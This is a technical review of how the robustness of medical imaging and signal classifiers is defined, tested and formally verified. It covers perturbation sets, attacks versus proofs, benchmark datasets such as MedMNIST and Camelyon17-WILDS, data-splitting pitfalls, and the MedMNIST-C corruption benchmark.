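# Testing and verifying the robustness of medical neural networks: benchmark datasets and methods

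## What it means for a medical neural network to be robust

A neural network is a computer program with many adjustable parameters, which a training algorithm sets from examples. Medical networks take in a scan, a photograph or a recorded signal such as an electrocardiogram, and produce a diagnosis, a risk score or the outline of an organ. Such a network is robust if its output stays correct despite changes to the input that have no medical meaning, such as those caused by a different scanner, a slightly longer exposure or a little electronic noise.

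Networks that are not robust can do well in testing and badly in use. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (Petersen, Potdevin et al., 2022) collects several cases. One system diagnosed hip fractures mainly from patient traits and hospital process variables, almost regardless of the X-ray. A pneumonia detector worked poorly on radiographs from outside sites. Surgical markings on the skin influenced the output of a melanoma classifier.

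### Scores, margins and perturbation sets

A classifier is a function f from a vector x of d numbers to a vector of k scores, one per class. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) defines the predicted class in the usual way, as the class with the highest score, or argmax f(x). For example, a greyscale chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 50,176. If a network that chooses among three classes gives it scores of 2.1 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), 1.3 for no finding and 0.4 for pneumonia, the prediction is effusion. The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class, here 2.1 − 1.3 = 0.8. The prediction stays the same as long as the margin is above zero.

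Many real chest X-ray models report several findings at once and compare each score with its own threshold. The distance from score to threshold then does the work of the margin, as it does for Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*

A perturbation is any change to an input, and the perturbation set S(x) holds all the changed versions of x that a robustness claim covers. The most common choice limits every pixel separately. The L-infinity distance between two images is the largest difference at any single pixel,

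‖x' − x‖∞ = max over i of |x'ᵢ − xᵢ|,

and S(x) then contains every image within a radius epsilon of x. Ordinary image files have 256 grey levels, from 0 for black to 255 for white, and software usually rescales them to run from 0 to 1. A radius of 2/255 therefore lets each pixel move by at most two grey levels up or down, whatever its neighbours do. A pixel at level 120 may end up anywhere from 118 to 122. That is hardly visible, yet even in whole grey levels the set around one X-ray contains about 5^50,176 images, a number with some 35,000 digits. (X-ray detectors often record 4,096 levels. On that scale the same radius is about 32 levels each way.)

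L2 distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences, so it measures change across the whole image. Shifting every pixel of the example image by two grey levels gives an L2 distance of 2/255 × √50,176 ≈ 1.76. An L2 limit of 1.76 would also allow three pixels to change from black to white (√3 ≈ 1.73), but an L-infinity limit of 2/255 would not, so a radius is meaningful only when its distance measure is given.

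S(x) can also be defined by a transformation instead of a distance. It could contain every version of the X-ray rotated by up to five degrees, or every uniform brightness shift of up to ten grey levels. Neither set is a subset of the L-infinity set above. For example, a small rotation can move the edge of a rib across a pixel and change that pixel by dozens of grey levels.

### Local robustness

Local robustness at an input x is the statement

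for all x' in S(x): argmax f(x') = argmax f(x).

In the example, effusion must keep the highest score on every image in S(x). A single image where it does not is a counterexample and makes the statement false.

Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, use this form of the definition. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) instead requires argmax f(x') to equal the true label. The two versions differ only when the network misclassifies the original image. If the network gives the same wrong label to every image in S(x), it satisfies Le and Cao's definition but not the other.

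Robustness is defined separately at each input, and *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) proves that no useful network is robust at every input. If a network assigns one input to class a and another to class b, its answer must switch somewhere on the line between them, and at that point an arbitrarily small perturbation changes it. Proofs of robustness at selected inputs therefore do not extend to the inputs between them, so evaluators report a share of test inputs. The most common measure is robust accuracy, the share that the network classifies correctly both unperturbed and under every perturbation in the perturbation set.

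### Stability without correctness

A network that always outputs "no finding" satisfies the local robustness formula at every X-ray and every radius. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, point out that such a constant classifier is completely consistent, but its accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes. This problem is worse in medical screening, because most patients are healthy. If 95 of 100 X-rays are normal, the constant classifier has 95% accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, but it misses every sick patient. This failure is visible only when results are reported separately for each class.

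Accuracy is just as poor a guide to stability. Le and Cao trained ten networks on images of handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. The networks were almost equally accurate, with a mean of 99.47% and a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. Le and Cao then ran a verifier, software that tries to prove local robustness, on 100 test images per network. At an L-infinity radius of 0.007, it proved robustness for 54.3% of images on average, with a standard deviation across networks of 28.9 points. Some of that spread may reflect how easy each network is to analyse, since the verifier had five minutes per image and any image it could not settle counted as unproved.

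The two properties also differ because, as Zhang and Sun note, a neighbour of a correctly classified image can receive the same prediction and still be misclassified if its true label is different. For example, suppose a faint lung nodule stands out from its background by three grey levels. If each pixel can change by up to two levels, S(x) includes images in which the nodule has vanished, and a network that still reports it is stable but wrong. A perturbation set therefore makes sense only if a radiologist would give every image in it the same label.

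### Three properties under one name

*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) lists seventeen robustness concepts, including robustness to the scanner vendor, to the passage of time and to changes in how common a disease is. For imaging and signal networks, most of the confusion about the term comes from three properties.

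*Stability under small perturbations* is local robustness as defined above, usually with a small L-infinity or L2 radius. It is a worst-case property, so it does not depend on how likely an image that violates it is to occur.

*Stability under acquisition faults* is robustness to blur, noise, over-exposure, patient movement and similar faults. These changes can be large and plainly visible, and the usual measure is average accuracy at a few fixed strengths. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) calls this corruption robustness and contrasts it with adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs crafted to cause an error. It also reports earlier findings that robustness to small pixel changes does not imply robustness to spatial transformations, and that a defence built for one distance measure may fail under another.

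*Performance at another hospital* depends on how a model handles a distribution shift, which is a difference between the distribution of the data it was trained on and that of the data it is used on. The local robustness formula cannot express this, because it compares the model's answers on an X-ray x and an altered copy x', and the new hospital's images come from other patients, with no originals to compare against. The same physical effect can cause either a perturbation or a distribution shift. Blur that a tester adds to one image is a perturbation, while a detector that blurs every image in a clinic produces a distribution shift.

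Researchers define "robustness" differently. *Strategies to Improve the Robustness and Generalizability of Deep Learning Segmentation* (Tran, Zeevi and Payabvash, 2025) uses the term only for robustness to variation in scanners, protocols, positioning, artifacts and noise, and calls performance on entirely new datasets "generalizability". However, one of the standards reviewed by Wang and colleagues includes shifts between datasets under corruption robustness.

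Studies differ widely in how much a network's performance changes when it is tested on images from a different hospital. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven network designs on each of four public chest X-ray collections and tested every network on all four. They measured AUROC, the probability that a network scores a random image with the finding above a random image without it (0.5 is chance). One design trained on Spanish images reached 0.944 on Spanish images, 0.814 on images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), 0.646 on images from Stanford and 0.578 on images from Boston. In contrast, Chapagai and colleagues trained a network on NIH images whose average AUROC over ten findings was 0.829 on NIH images and 0.893 on X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi. Five radiologists had agreed on each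 label in the Hanoi collection, and these cleaner labels may explain the gain. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed and had to map four sets of labels onto one another, so the change of hospital probably doesn't fully explain their near-chance results.

A network can fail seriously on new data even if its AUROC drops only slightly. When Chapagai and colleagues moved a network from NIH to Stanford images, its average AUROC over eight findings fell only from 0.857 to 0.824. The network still ranked patients reasonably well, but with the decision thresholds unchanged, its sensitivity for edema (the share of true cases it flags) fell from 0.424 to 0.008.

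A performance gap between two hospitals also does not show what caused it. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), the report on a recent competition, warns against attributing the gap to the site alone, because the competition's two test sets also differed in disease frequency, case mix, view, resolution and brightness. In one set, 245 of 305 images showed scoliosis. A perturbation test avoids this problem because everything except the chosen change stays fixed.

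### What medical researchers have studied

The broadest count comes from Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*. They searched three databases in March 2023, found 8,585 records and kept 274. From these they extracted 526 combinations of medical specialty, data type, model type and robustness concept, and sorted the concepts into eight groups:

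- input perturbations and alterations
- missing data
- label noise, meaning errors in the training labels
- imbalanced data, where one class is rare
- feature extraction and selection
- model specification and learning, such as the choice of settings
- external data and domain shift
- adversarial attacks

Input perturbations were the most common concept, with 142 of the 526 combinations (27%), and imbalanced data was the least common, with 15 (3%). Input perturbations and external data were the most studied concepts across all model types. How often the other concepts were studied depended heavily on the kind of data and model. The review reports these differences as percentages of the combinations in each row.

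| Data or model type | Combinations | Concepts studied |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 167 | label noise 23%, adversarial attacks 22% |
| Omics (large-scale molecular measurements) | 105 | feature extraction and selection 22% |
| Features computed from images | 84 | feature extraction and selection 33% |
| Clinical data | 82 | missing data 20% |
| Physiological signals | 41 | adversarial attacks 7% |
| Deep learning | 269 | label noise 16%, adversarial attacks 15% |
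| Machine learning other than deep learning | 134 | adversarial attacks 0% |
| Linear regression | 64 | adversarial attacks 0% |
| Hybrids of deep and other methods | 15 | label noise 13%, adversarial attacks 0% |

In early 2023, only about three of the 41 combinations covered by adversarial testing (7%) involved networks that read heart, brain and other body signals, while roughly 37 involved images. These counts measure researchers' attention rather than the robustness of any model. They depend on the search terms, which centred on "robust", "noise" and "perturbation" and could miss work that used "stability" or "reliability" instead. The search was also too early to cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. Xian and colleagues examined more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness assessment for 31.4%. The most common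 evidence, found for 33.3%, was consistent performance across several datasets. They do not consider this a rigorous guarantee because the relationships between the datasets are generally unknown.

Balendran and colleagues remark that adversarial attacks do not occur in real clinical settings, since developers and testers usually create them. Xian and colleagues add that an image found within a distance limit may not look like anything a scanner produces. Both are fair objections to predicting clinical error rates from attack results. They are weaker objections to using an attack to check a claim about every image in S(x), since such a claim must hold for the unnatural images too.

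### What four kinds of evidence establish

| Evidence | If the network passes | If the network fails | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on altered data | It was accurate on those altered images | That fault, at that strength, lowers accuracy | Other faults, strengths and patients |
| Adversarial attack | This search found no counterexample | Local robustness is false at that input | After a pass, whether a counterexample exists |
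| Proof by a verifier | No counterexample exists in S(x) | Either a counterexample, or no decision | Everything outside S(x) |
| Guarantee based on sampling | A bound holds with a stated confidence, such as 95% | The samples do not support the bound | Rare failures, and a small chance that the bound is wrong |

An attack is a search for a counterexample. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that image. If it finds none, a counterexample may still exist, because the search may have started in the wrong place, stopped too early or followed misleading directions. Even a million attempts would cover only a tiny fraction of the images within 2/255 of one X-ray. Zhang and Sun therefore treat attack results as an overestimate of robustness and proofs as an underestimate. Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 X-rays correctly, an attack breaks 30 of the 90, and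 a verifier proves 45 of the remaining 60. Robust accuracy then lies between 45% and 60%, and reporting only the 60% would count the 15 undecided X-rays as robust.

Checking every image is impossible, so a proof computes limits on the scores. *TorchLean* (2026) describes the usual condition: if the predicted class's lowest possible score in S(x) exceeds the highest possible score of any other class, the answer cannot change. In the example, a verifier might establish that the effusion score never falls below 1.7 and that no other score rises above 1.6. That proof would cover all 5^50,176 images in S(x), but not a rotation, another patient's X-ray, or a uniform brightness shift of three grey levels, which lies just outside the set.

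Random sampling cannot guarantee the worst case. If 3,000 independent random perturbations of the X-ray leave the prediction unchanged, then with 95% confidence fewer than about 0.1% of perturbations drawn in the same way would change it. That may be all a hospital needs to know about random sensor noise. But it doesn't show that the prediction stays the same for all perturbations in the set, as the definition requires, because 0.1% of the set is still an enormous number of images, and an attack needs only one of them.

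## Choosing the datasets to test on

Robust accuracy depends on which inputs are in the test set. A network may be stable on clean X-rays of adults but unstable on X-rays of children, and a test set without children's X-rays will not reveal the instability.

In *Recommendations for the creation of benchmark datasets for reproducible artificial intelligence*, Sourlos, Vliegenthart and colleagues (2024) advise starting from the use case, which includes the disease, the type of image, the patients and the kind of clinic. For example, they consider scans from a population screening programme unsuitable for testing software meant for routine hospital CT, because the scan protocols and the frequency of disease differ. Robustness researchers often start instead with a public dataset that is easy to load.

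### The datasets in common use

| Dataset | Content and task | Size | Resolution | Origin | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMNIST v2 | 18 sets of small images; classification | 708,069 2D and 9,998 3D images | 28 × 28 or 28 × 28 × 28 | Mostly older public datasets | Lost detail, simplified labels |
| MedMNIST+ | The same sets, larger images | As above | Up to 224 × 224 or 64 × 64 × 64 | As above | No MRI or PET in the 2D sets |
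| JSRT | Chest X-rays; lung nodules | 247 | 2,048 × 2,048 | Japan and US, scanned film | No other disease |
| Montgomery | Chest X-rays; tuberculosis, lung outlines | 138 | 4,020 × 4,892 | Screening in Maryland | Small, mostly clear cases |
| Shenzhen | Chest X-rays; tuberculosis | 662 | About 3,000 × 3,000 | Outpatients in China | One hospital |
| HAM10000 (ISIC) | Skin lesions; seven diagnoses | 10,015 | 600 × 450 | Australia and Austria | Repeated lesions |
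| CVC-ClinicDB | Colonoscopy frames; polyp outlines | 612 | 384 × 288 | Videos from Barcelona | Near-identical frames |
| KiTS | CT; kidney and tumour segmentation | 1,329 volumes over all editions | Mostly 512 × 512 per slice | US patients | Editions share scans |
| MIT-BIH | Heart signals; types of heartbeat | 48 half-hour recordings | 360 samples per second | Boston, 1970s | Few people |
| CHB-MIT | Brain signals; seizures | 23 cases | 256 samples per second | Boston children's hospital | Few people |

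In *MedMNIST v2*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2021) shrank 18 collections to the format of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, so software written for digits can process them with few changes. They also simplified some tasks. The breast ultrasound set merges normal and benign images into one class, the rib fracture set omits one fracture type, and the lung nodule set leaves out nodules of intermediate malignancy. Removing borderline cases probably raises the margins and therefore the robust accuracy. Yang and colleagues state that the images are not intended for clinical use.

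MedMNIST+ adds 2D images of 64, 128 and 224 pixels per side, and *Manifold Topological Deep Learning for Biomedical Data* (2025) also lists 3D images of 64 voxels per side. MedMNIST-C, another offshoot, adds simulated acquisition faults. A result labelled "224" can come from enlarged 28-pixel images or from the larger images in MedMNIST+. Yang and colleagues enlarged their 28-pixel images to 224 pixels, which restores no detail, and the average accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard image network, went from 81.9% to 82.1%. *Rethinking model prototyping through the MedMNIST+ dataset collection* (Doerrich, Di Salvo and colleagues, 2024) used the larger MedMNIST+ images, and the same network design went from 79.7% to 86.2%. The two papers also give slightly different image counts for the abdominal organ sets, so a report should name the release it used.

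Accuracy can mislead on MedMNIST's chest X-rays, which have 14 yes-or-no labels each. ResNet-18 reaches 94.7% accuracy, but its AUROC is only 0.768. Doerrich and colleagues rate the label balance at 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, which corresponds to roughly one positive label in twenty. A classifier that always predicts "absent" would therefore be about as accurate as ResNet-18.

The three older chest X-ray sets are small but have good resolution. JSRT, named after the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology, contains 100 malignant nodules, 54 benign ones and 93 images without nodules, according to *GAN-based bone suppression using a combined loss function*. *A review on lung boundary detection in chest X-rays* notes that these nodules do not change the shape or texture of the lungs, which makes JSRT an easy test for a network that outlines the lungs. *Automatic lung segmentation in chest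 X-ray images using improved U-Net* reports excellent scores on JSRT and Montgomery and describes neither as especially difficult, because disease is mild, image quality is high and no foreign objects cover the lungs. A segmentation network that is stable on these images may still fail on a patient with tubes, wires or a collapsed lung.

Some later papers describe these datasets incorrectly. The segmentation paper just mentioned describes JSRT's nodules as tuberculosis. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* reports 336 normal and 326 tuberculosis images for Shenzhen, whereas *Cross Dataset Analysis of Domain Shift in CXR Lung Region Detection* and *Respiratory Disease Detection* report 326 normal and 336 tuberculosis images. Counting the labels in the files is safer than copying the counts from a paper.

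The KiTS total for CT comes from *Project Imaging-X* (Tang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 1,000 open datasets. The total adds up the editions of a recurring competition. Later editions reuse earlier scans, so the number of different patients is lower.

The two signal datasets, MIT-BIH and CHB-MIT, have many samples from few people. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2024), in *VNN*, used both to test networks designed for easy verification. They trained a separate network for each person and divided that person's data into training, validation and test parts. From MIT-BIH they kept only the 14 people with at least two types of heartbeat. In CHB-MIT they had between 44 and 1,009 samples per patient and used 20% of them for testing, which leaves about nine test samples for the patient with the fewest. Training and testing on the same person suits a device that a clinic calibrates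 for its wearer, but the results do not apply to a device that must work on a new patient without calibration.

### Datasets from several hospitals or scanners

To test robustness to a real distribution shift, an evaluator trains a network on images from some sites, tests it on images from another, and compares the result with its performance on held-out images from the training sites. This requires a dataset that records which site each image came from.

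Camelyon17-WILDS, the standard example, consists of small patches of microscope slides of lymph nodes from five Dutch hospitals, and the task is to recognise tumour tissue. Three hospitals supply the training images, a fourth supplies images for tuning, and the fifth supplies the test images. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues introduced the dataset in *WILDS* (2021) and found that a conventionally trained network was about 93% accurate on patches from the training hospitals and about 70% accurate on patches from the fifth. All the test images come from one hospital, so the drop in accuracy could be quite different elsewhere.

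MedMNIST contains a similar test that is easy to overlook. The 7,180 test images in its colon tissue set come from a different clinical centre than the training and validation images. ResNet-18 classifies 90.7% of these test images correctly. To measure the drop in accuracy between centres, a user must also score the network on the validation images, because Yang and colleagues report only test results.

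In *Investigating the Quality of DermaMNIST and Fitzpatrick17k Dermatological Image Datasets*, Abhishek, Jain and Hamarneh (2024) trained and tested ResNet-18 on separate parts of HAM10000, a dataset of skin images, and it reached 84.7% at 224 × 224 pixels. When they trained it on all of HAM10000 and tested it on the 1,511 test images from a 2018 ISIC competition, it reached only 68.5%. The mix of diagnoses was similar, so a change in disease frequency probably does not explain the drop.

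Their other comparison used Fitzpatrick17k, which combines photographs of 114 skin conditions from two online atlases. Accuracy was 24.1% on a random test set, 16.6% when the network trained on the larger atlas and was tested on the smaller, and 5.2% when the atlases were swapped. These drops overstate the effect of changing the source, because the training sets also shrank, from 7,975 images to 6,129 and 2,175 respectively. A fair comparison would use training sets of equal size.

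Results for chest imaging are mixed. A change of hospital sharply lowered AUROC in Rafferty and Rajan's study but raised it in one of Chapagai and colleagues' tests. Sourlos and colleagues also cite mixed results. In one study, lung nodule detectors kept their high performance on CT scans from outside the usual public collection. In another, chest X-ray classifiers became less accurate for certain groups of patients when researchers tested them on data from another place and time.

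Other datasets can be used to test the effect of the scanner. M&Ms contains 375 heart MRI volumes from Siemens, Philips, GE and Canon scanners, and Tang and colleagues write that such collections show persistent performance gaps between manufacturers. AMOS, with 500 CT and 100 MRI scans of the abdomen, also covers several centres and manufacturers. However, if each hospital has only one brand of scanner, testers cannot separate the effect of the machine from that of the patients, even with these datasets.

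MRI reconstruction needs a different kind of test, because the network's output is an image. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction*, describe the scanner's measurements as

y = Ax + n,

where x is the true image, A is the measurement process and n is noise. To shorten a scan, a hospital records fewer measurements, and a network fills in what is missing. fastMRI, a public collection of raw measurements, makes it possible to train and test such networks. A distribution shift can enter through each term of the formula: a different body part changes x, a different receiver coil or sampling pattern changes A, and a weaker magnet makes n larger relative to the signal. A tester can simulate changes in A and n from existing data, but a new population of patients requires new scans. The drop is then a loss of similarity to a fully sampled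 scan. Average similarity can stay high even if a small lesion disappears, so a radiologist should also check the images. Heckel and colleagues count sensitivity to distribution shifts among the field's significant hurdles.

### What the public datasets cover

Tang and colleagues catalogued datasets released between 2000 and 2025, of which 502 are 2D, 591 are 3D and 77 are video.

| Scan type | Datasets | Volumes | Most datasets | Few datasets |
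|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 231 | 523,847 | Brain (155) | Heart (13), knee (2) |
| CT | 252 | 516,087 | Lung and chest (96) | Brain (19), bone and spine (10) |
| PET | 65 | 95,456 | Lung and chest (15) | Breast (3) |
| Ultrasound | 27 | 56,609 | Brain (9) | Heart (3), breast (1) |

The number of datasets matters more for testing robustness than the number of images. One collection, OpenMind, supplies 114,570 of the MRI volumes. Among 2D images, a single dataset on brain haemorrhage supplies 874,000 of about 1.4 million CT slices. A tester who wants a second, independent source of brain CT therefore has few options, despite the large number of slices. Microscope slides are the largest group of 2D images partly because researchers cut each slide into thousands of patches. Endoscopy accounts for 85.9% of the videos. Most datasets have labels for classification or segmentation, and far fewer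 support tasks such as aligning two scans of the same patient.

The survey's catalogue sorts datasets by dimension, scan type, task and body region, but not by the age, sex, ethnicity or country of the people scanned. Of the brain MRI collections it describes, one consists of healthy young adults and another of elderly people with dementia. An evaluator who finds a dataset by organ and scan type still has to read its documentation to learn whom it represents. Tang and colleagues also note that 3D ultrasound data come mainly from expensive hospital systems, and that handheld devices are underrepresented.

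### Errors in splitting, reuse and labelling

Images of the same patient resemble each other, so a network can score well on a patient it has already seen in training. All images of a patient should therefore be in the same part of the data. Abhishek and colleagues found that 641 lesions in DermaMNIST, the MedMNIST version of HAM10000, have images in both the training and test sets.

The corrected split moved the affected images into the training set. ResNet-18's accuracy at 28 × 28 pixels then rose from 73.5% to 82.5%, whereas it should have fallen if the overlap had inflated the original results. But the correction also enlarged the training set and changed which lesions remained in the test set, so the comparison does not measure the effect of the overlap.

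Patient and lesion IDs are not always reliable. Abhishek and colleagues used software to find the 1,000 most similar image pairs in HAM10000 and inspected those with different lesion IDs. In 18 pairs, both images showed the same lesion, and 7 of these pairs were split between parts of DermaMNIST.

Two other MedMNIST sets have a more basic problem, which is that their images come from very few sources. The kidney tissue set contains 236,386 cells from only three specimens, split almost exactly 70:10:20 into training, validation and test data, so cells from the same specimen are almost certainly in both the training and test data. The other set's 1,759 synapses all lie on one neuron of one rat. Test results on these sets measure performance only on new cells or synapses from the same source, however many images there are.

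Reuse of test data is harder to detect. Developers of foundation models often train on many merged public datasets, and the same images can appear under several names. For example, Tang and colleagues report that MedMNIST's retinal set contains the same images as a dataset called OCT2017. In lung CT, LUNA16 and MedMNIST's nodule set both derive from LIDC-IDRI, so training a model on LUNA16 probably exposes it to patients from the nodule set. Sourlos and colleagues cite a review in which 49% of studies of lung nodule software used LIDC-IDRI, LUNA or a dataset derived from them.

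To avoid testing a model on images it was trained on, a tester can trace every training dataset to its original source and then search for near-duplicates of the test images. If the developer does not disclose the training data, newly collected images are the safest choice.

Wrong labels also limit what a robustness test can show. Two dermatologists checked 504 images from Fitzpatrick17k and agreed that 69.0% clearly showed the disease on the label and that 3.4% had the wrong label. Abhishek and colleagues found 1,425 pairs of extremely similar images in the dataset, nearly all of them duplicates, and the two diagnoses differed in 93 of these pairs. If a network gives both images in one of those 93 pairs the same diagnosis, at least one answer is counted as wrong, so these pairs lower the robust accuracy of a stable network. The conflicting labels do not affect a test that compares the network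 only with its own original prediction, as in Le and Cao's definition.

Sourlos and colleagues prefer labels based on biopsy or long follow-up, such as two years without growth for a benign lung nodule. When labels can only come from readers' opinions, they recommend reporting the readers' experience and examining the cases on which the readers disagreed. These cases also matter in a robustness test, because a small change to an ambiguous image may reasonably change the diagnosis.

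The patients in a test set should match those the network will serve. MIMIC-CXR, a popular "external" test set of chest X-rays, comes mainly from one hospital's emergency department. The healthy people in the Montgomery and Shenzhen datasets have a mean age of 36.1 years, so a network trained to tell them from older patients with another disease may learn to recognise age instead. Sourlos and colleagues advise keeping the natural frequency of disease in data used to predict performance in practice, and balancing the classes in training data. Keeping the natural frequency leaves few test images of rare diseases, so results for those diseases should be reported separately with their confidence intervals, which will be wide.

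Sourlos and colleagues also discuss harmonisation, which reduces differences between scanners, for instance by equalising the distribution of grey levels. In a robustness test, this can remove the shift under study. Harmonisation is legitimate if the clinic will apply the same step to each new patient. Sourlos and colleagues point out that ComBat, a common statistical method for numerical image features, does not meet this condition because it must process training and test data together.

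### What a smaller image leaves out

Verification studies often use 28 × 28 images because proofs become much harder as networks and inputs grow. Shrinking an image from 224 × 224 pixels to 28 × 28 merges each 8 × 8 block of pixels into one and reduces the inputs from 50,176 to 784. A first layer that connects every pixel to 100 neurons then has 78,400 weights instead of about 5 million.

JSRT shows how much detail shrinking an image can remove. One original pixel covers 0.175 mm, so an image is 2,048 × 0.175 ≈ 358 mm wide. After shrinking, a pixel covers 1.6 mm at 224 × 224 and 12.8 mm at 28 × 28. *Automated chest screening based on a hybrid model of transfer learning* gives the nodules' diameters as 5 to 40 mm. A 5 mm nodule is about three pixels wide at 224 × 224, but at 28 × 28 it covers only about 12% of one pixel's area.

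Suppose this nodule is 40 grey levels brighter than the tissue around it, and the software averages each block. A nodule inside one block makes the resulting pixel 0.12 × 40 = 4.8 levels brighter. If it lies where four blocks meet, each of the four pixels becomes only 1.2 levels brighter. At an L-infinity radius of 2/255, the perturbation set then includes an image with no trace of the nodule, and a proof that the network always reports one would be a proof of an error. (MedMNIST uses cubic spline interpolation instead of averaging, so the exact numbers differ.)

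A robustness proof on shrunken images can also apply to the full-size originals if the medical product itself shrinks its input by averaging blocks of pixels. If no original pixel changes by more than epsilon, no block average does either. The proof therefore covers the shrinking step and the network together, for every full-size perturbation within epsilon. It does not cover a different network that reads the full-size image.

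Intermediate sizes may be a reasonable compromise. Doerrich and colleagues found that ResNet-18's average accuracy over twelve datasets was 83.4% at 64 × 64 pixels, 85.7% at 128 × 128 and 86.2% at 224 × 224. But this average includes tasks such as recognising whole organs, for which fine detail matters less. Before choosing a size, a tester should shrink an image containing the smallest lesion that the network must find, then compare the lesion's contrast with epsilon.

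## Testing image classifiers on simulated acquisition faults

A corruption benchmark is a test set altered by simulated faults at several fixed strengths. Most follow ImageNet-C, which Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich built in 2019 by applying fifteen faults, such as snow, fog and blur, to everyday photographs at five strengths each. Snow and fog don't apply to ultrasound, so *MedMNIST-C* (Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig, 2024) uses faults that occur in each of nine kinds of medical imaging, chosen from a review of the literature. It applies them to the test images of twelve MedMNIST+ datasets at 224 × 224 pixels.

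### How MedMNIST-C simulates faults

| Images | Noise | Blur | Brightness and colour | Specific to the task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, blood cells | None | Defocus, motion | Brightness ±, contrast ±, saturation | Stain deposits, air bubbles | 11 |
| Chest X-ray, abdominal CT | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Gaussian | Brightness ±, contrast ± | Gamma correction ± | 13 |
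| Skin lesions | Gaussian, speckle, impulse, shot | Defocus, motion, zoom | Brightness ±, contrast ± | Black corners, printed characters | 15 |
| Retinal photographs | Gaussian, speckle | Defocus, motion | Darker, less contrast | None | 8 |
| Kidney cells | Impulse | Gaussian | Brightness ±, contrast ± | None | 8 |
| Retinal OCT (cross-sections made with light) | Speckle | Defocus, motion | Less contrast | None | 6 |
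| Breast ultrasound | Speckle | Motion | Brightness ±, less contrast | None | 7 |

The totals include JPEG compression and pixelation, which are applied to every dataset, and count each ± as two faults. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each pixel, speckle noise multiplies each pixel by a random factor, and impulse noise turns scattered pixels black or white. Shot noise imitates the randomness of counting a limited number of photons. Gamma correction lightens or darkens the mid-greys but leaves black and white unchanged.

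Di Salvo and colleagues set the five strengths separately for each dataset. Brightening, for example, might range from a factor of 1.1 at level 1 to 1.9 at level 5. If the software multiplies each pixel by that factor, a pixel with a grey value of 120 rises to 132 at level 1 and 228 at level 5, where any pixel that started above 134 turns white. Even at level 1, the pixel's value changes by 12, six times the L-infinity radius of 2/255 used as an example earlier.

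Severity level 3 of one fault is not comparable with level 3 of another. *MedFM-Robust* (2026), a benchmark for segmentation and vision-language models, calibrates its levels by structural similarity (SSIM), a score that equals 1 for identical images. This puts the levels on a common scale but doesn't make them equally hard for a network. Chuah, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Generation of Medical Imaging Classifiers Robust to Common Perturbations*, measured an average SSIM of 0.827 for blurred chest X-rays, 0.678 for noisy ones and 0.632 for ones with altered contrast. Blur changed the images least by this measure but raised the networks' error more than noise or altered contrast did.

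The levels also don't reflect how often each fault occurs in a clinic, so an average over them is not an expected error rate. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) argues for measuring the probability that a network stays correct under randomly drawn natural faults. This probability is closer to what a hospital wants to know, provided the distribution of faults there is known.

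Di Salvo and colleagues released 183.6 GB of altered images. They left out the kidney cell images for lack of space, but users can generate them with the accompanying software. Every strength setting is in a file listed on the software's PyPI page, *MedMNIST-C*. A test report should give the software version and attach that file, because readers need it to know how much "brightness, level 4" changes an image.

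### Balanced error, BE and relative BE

Many of the twelve datasets have rare classes, so the benchmark uses balanced error. This is one minus the average, over the k classes, of the share of images in each class that the network gets right:

E = 1 − (1/k) × Σⱼ (correct images in class j / all images in class j).

The classifier described earlier, which always outputs "no finding", has an ordinary error of 5% and a balanced error of 50% on a test set of 95 normal X-rays and 5 abnormal ones.

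Some faults are harder than others, and the benchmark corrects for this by dividing by the errors of AlexNet, an image network from 2012. For a network f, a fault c and strengths s = 1 to 5,

BE_c = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s).

Relative BE, or rBE, compares the increases in error over the clean test set:

rBE_c = Σₛ [E(f, c, s) − E(f, clean)] / Σₛ [E(AlexNet, c, s) − E(AlexNet, clean)].

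Averaging over all faults of a dataset gives its BE and rBE. AlexNet scores 1 on both by definition, and lower is better. (Di Salvo and colleagues multiply the ratios by 100.)

Suppose blur raises AlexNet's error from 0.20 to 0.30 and another network's from 0.10 to 0.24, with the blurred errors averaged over five strengths. The other network's BE is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.8, and its rBE is 0.14 / 0.10 = 1.4. It has a lower error than AlexNet on blurred images, but blur increases its error more. A hospital choosing between the two would care mostly about their errors on blurred images, 0.24 and 0.30, which neither ratio gives.

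### Results for five networks

Di Salvo and colleagues took networks pretrained on everyday photographs, trained them on the clean medical images, and averaged the results over three random seeds. The table shows means over the twelve datasets, with BE and rBE scaled so that AlexNet is 100.

| Network | Balanced accuracy, clean | Balanced accuracy, altered | Loss in points | BE | rBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
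| AlexNet | 78.7% | 62.9% | 15.8 | 100 | 100 |
| ResNet50 | 75.4% | 56.2% | 19.2 | 131.5 | 166.1 |
| DenseNet121 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 20.4 | 114.8 | 148.4 |
| VGG16 | 80.5% | 65.9% | 14.6 | 93.0 | 114.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | 78.9% | 72.0% | 6.9 | 76.3 | 59.9 |

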